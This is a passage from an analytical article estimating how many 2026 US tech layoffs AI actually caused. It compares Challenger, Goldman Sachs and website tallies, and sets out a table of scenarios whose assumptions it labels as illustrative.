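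Even 71% is probably too high. Challenger has separate categories for financial companies and financial technology (FinTech). If it put Block's 4,000 cuts under FinTech and Visa's 2,600 under Financial, the maximum for Technology drops to about 121,400, or 68%.

The monthly totals don't give a useful minimum for AI-attributed cuts in tech. In every month, industries other than tech announced more cuts than all employers attributed to AI, so going by the totals alone, every AI-attributed cut could have been outside tech. But some were clearly in tech. Snap and Atlassian attributed cuts to AI, and Andy Challenger said in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' July report that AI-related cutting had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". The firm had found only one AI-attributed cut in health care, of 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth provider in October 2025.

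From his description, most of the AI-attributed cuts before the autumn seem to have been in tech. If 80% of the AI-attributed cuts through October were in tech, that is about 97,000. Consumer-goods makers and insurers accounted for so much of November's total that 3,000 is a reasonable allowance for tech that month. The sum is about 100,000, or 56% of tech cuts through November. Both the 80% and the 3,000 are guesses.

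### The TradingPlatforms count

TradingPlatforms, a website that compares online brokers, also arrived at 56%, but for tech companies worldwide. It counted 163,427 tech layoffs by early August 2026 and found that companies had cited AI as a factor in 91,215 of them, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). The match with the estimate above is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure, because that estimate depends on the guess of 80%.

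The website seems to require only a loose connection to AI before attributing layoffs to it. Its analyst, Stanislava Savisheva, said that the layoffs at three software and networking companies were all blamed on AI. One of them, Monday.com, was reorganising around its AI Work Platform, which is a fairly direct link. Cisco connected its 4,000 cuts to its AI strategy. But the only link IANS gives for ServiceNow is that its AI products passed $1 billion in annual contract value around the same time, and the company could have laid people off for some other reason.

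TradingPlatforms also counts layoffs generously. Its total in early August was about a third larger than Layoffs.fyi's total on 2 September, and it put Oracle's cuts at 25,254, compared with about 21,000 on Layoffs.fyi.

If TradingPlatforms counted all of Oracle's cuts as AI-related, they alone make up 28% of its AI total, and reclassifying them as unrelated to AI would lower AI's share of tech layoffs from 56% to 40%. Oracle seems to have made the cuts mostly to free up money for data centres, so their classification depends on whether layoffs that fund AI count as caused by AI.

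Programs.com, a website that lists degree courses, keeps a still looser tally. Its *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), last updated in October 2026, includes 172,871 AI-related job cuts at 37 companies for 2026. It spans several industries and countries and also covers targets that companies may take years to reach. Its total for 2025 is 150,606, nearly three times the number Challenger attributed to AI.

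Duarte set out to include only layoffs where the company named AI or automation as a driver, but some entries don't meet that standard. The list includes 1,700 job cuts at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The entry cites record orders from the AI boom and the finance chief's statement that the company was making changes "at a moment of strength", but neither is evidence that AI led to the cuts. The list also includes both of Amazon's large rounds, although Jassy said the first wasn't really AI-driven.

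### Goldman's count

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 for which the company had named AI as the reason, Lichtenberg reports. Challenger's count since 2023 had reached 214,218 by the end of November, according to 中财网, which implies about 193,000 by the end of October. The two counts are within 8% of each other, which suggests that Goldman and Challenger interpret the same announcements in much the same way, but doesn't show that the announcements are true.

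Goldman gives a number of layoffs but not their share of the total. In Challenger's data, AI accounts for about 6% of the about 3.4 million job cuts announced from January 2023 through November 2026. Two thirds of the AI-attributed cuts came in 2026.

Goldman also estimated AI's effect on employment using a model rather than company statements. As of June 2026, it put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. This estimate includes jobs that companies never filled and subtracts jobs that AI created. It would total 121,000 jobs over 11 months, close to the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI, but the two figures don't necessarily cover the same jobs. Neither Goldman nor Challenger estimates how many tech layoffs would not have happened without AI.

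### An estimate for tech

Three adjustments can turn the 100,000 AI-attributed tech cuts into a rough estimate of the cuts AI caused.

- Subtract cuts that companies credited to AI but would have made anyway.
- Add cuts that AI caused but companies put down to restructuring, market conditions or some other broad reason.
- Decide whether to keep cuts that companies made to pay for AI.

The second adjustment requires guessing how many tech cuts had a broad reason. Across all industries through August, broad reasons covered 54% of the cuts that employers didn't attribute to AI. Applying that percentage to the other 78,450 tech cuts gives about 43,000.

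The middle case in the table subtracts 30% of the AI-attributed cuts and adds 20% of the 43,000. That gives 70,000 plus 8,600, or 78,600 cuts. The first row makes no adjustments, and each row below the middle case changes one of its assumptions. All the rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Assumption | Tech cuts caused by AI | Share of 178,450 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers' statements taken at face value | 100,000 | 56% |
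| **Middle case** | 78,600 | 44% |
| Subtract only 10% for AI washing | 98,600 | 55% |
| Subtract 50% for AI washing | 58,600 | 33% |
| Add none of the cuts with broad reasons | 70,000 | 39% |
| Add 40% of the cuts with broad reasons | 87,200 | 49% |
| Start from 76,000 AI-attributed tech cuts, not 100,000 | 64,300 | 36% |
| Leave out cuts made to pay for AI, if they are half of the middle case | 39,300 | 22% |

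Block's layoffs give some support for the 30% figure. If Block would otherwise have stopped at the 10% reduction reported earlier in February, about a quarter of the cuts it attributed to AI would have happened without AI. Other companies may have exaggerated AI's role much more. But Block is only one case, and its earlier plan may also have depended partly on AI.

Amazon is the most important company in the 43,000 cuts attributed to broad reasons, because its January round of 16,000 makes up 37% of them. Challenger must have counted all or nearly all of that round under Technology, since Retail had only 12,946 cuts through July and Warehousing had too few by the end of May. Adding 40% of the 43,000 to the AI total would therefore mean roughly that AI caused Amazon's whole January round and very few of the other companies' cuts. That seems too much, given what Amazon said about management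 layers. Adding none assumes that Amazon's interest in AI had no effect on the size of the round, which is also hard to believe.

The row that starts from 76,000 assumes that 60% of the AI-attributed cuts through October were in tech, compared with 80% in the middle case. Challenger already records the industry and the reason for every cut, so it could remove this uncertainty by publishing the reasons separately for each industry.

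The estimate depends most on whether layoffs made to pay for AI are counted. Leaving them out halves it, from 44% to 22%. The allowance for AI washing would have to rise from 10% to 50% to make as much difference. Better evidence about companies' motives wouldn't settle whether to count these layoffs, because two people could agree on exactly why Oracle laid off its staff and still disagree about whether AI caused it.

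The number of cuts made to pay for AI is also uncertain. If they were a quarter of the cuts attributed to AI in the middle case, leaving them out would lower AI's share to 33%. If they were three quarters, the share would fall to 11%. Half is plausible because Oracle and Meta, the clearest examples, cut about 31,400 jobs between them by September. Some of those jobs were outside the United States, but other companies also wanted money for AI. Atlassian gave both AI funding and changed staffing needs as reasons for its layoffs, so they don't clearly belong to either category.

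Changing several assumptions together widens the range considerably. Subtracting half the AI-attributed cuts, adding none of those attributed to broad reasons and excluding half the remainder as funding puts the share of tech cuts caused by AI at 14%. Subtracting only a tenth, adding 40% of the cuts attributed to broad reasons and including funding puts it at 60%. Both are possible, but each requires every assumption to err in the same direction.

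### A check against other industries

Another approach is to compare tech cuts with cuts elsewhere, which doesn't rely on stated reasons. Employers outside tech and government announced roughly 30% fewer cuts through November 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If tech cuts had also fallen by 30%, there would have been about 107,000. The actual total was about 71,000 higher, an excess equal to 40% of all tech cuts in 2026.

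The result depends on which industries are in the comparison. Retail and warehousing cuts each fell by 77%, for reasons that may have little to do with tech. Without those two industries, cuts elsewhere fell by only about 15%, and tech's excess is about 48,000, or 27%.

AI could have caused 78,600 tech cuts in a year when the total rose by only about 25,000, but only if other causes weakened at the same time. In the middle case, tech companies would have announced about 100,000 cuts without AI, a third fewer than in 2025. That is plausible given how much cuts fell elsewhere.

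However, the excess includes the effects of anything that hit tech harder than other industries in 2026, such as a fall in demand for particular products. Over-hiring is a less likely explanation, since companies had as much of it to correct in 2025. The method also misses some of AI's effect, because the starting figure already includes the AI-related cuts tech companies made in 2025.
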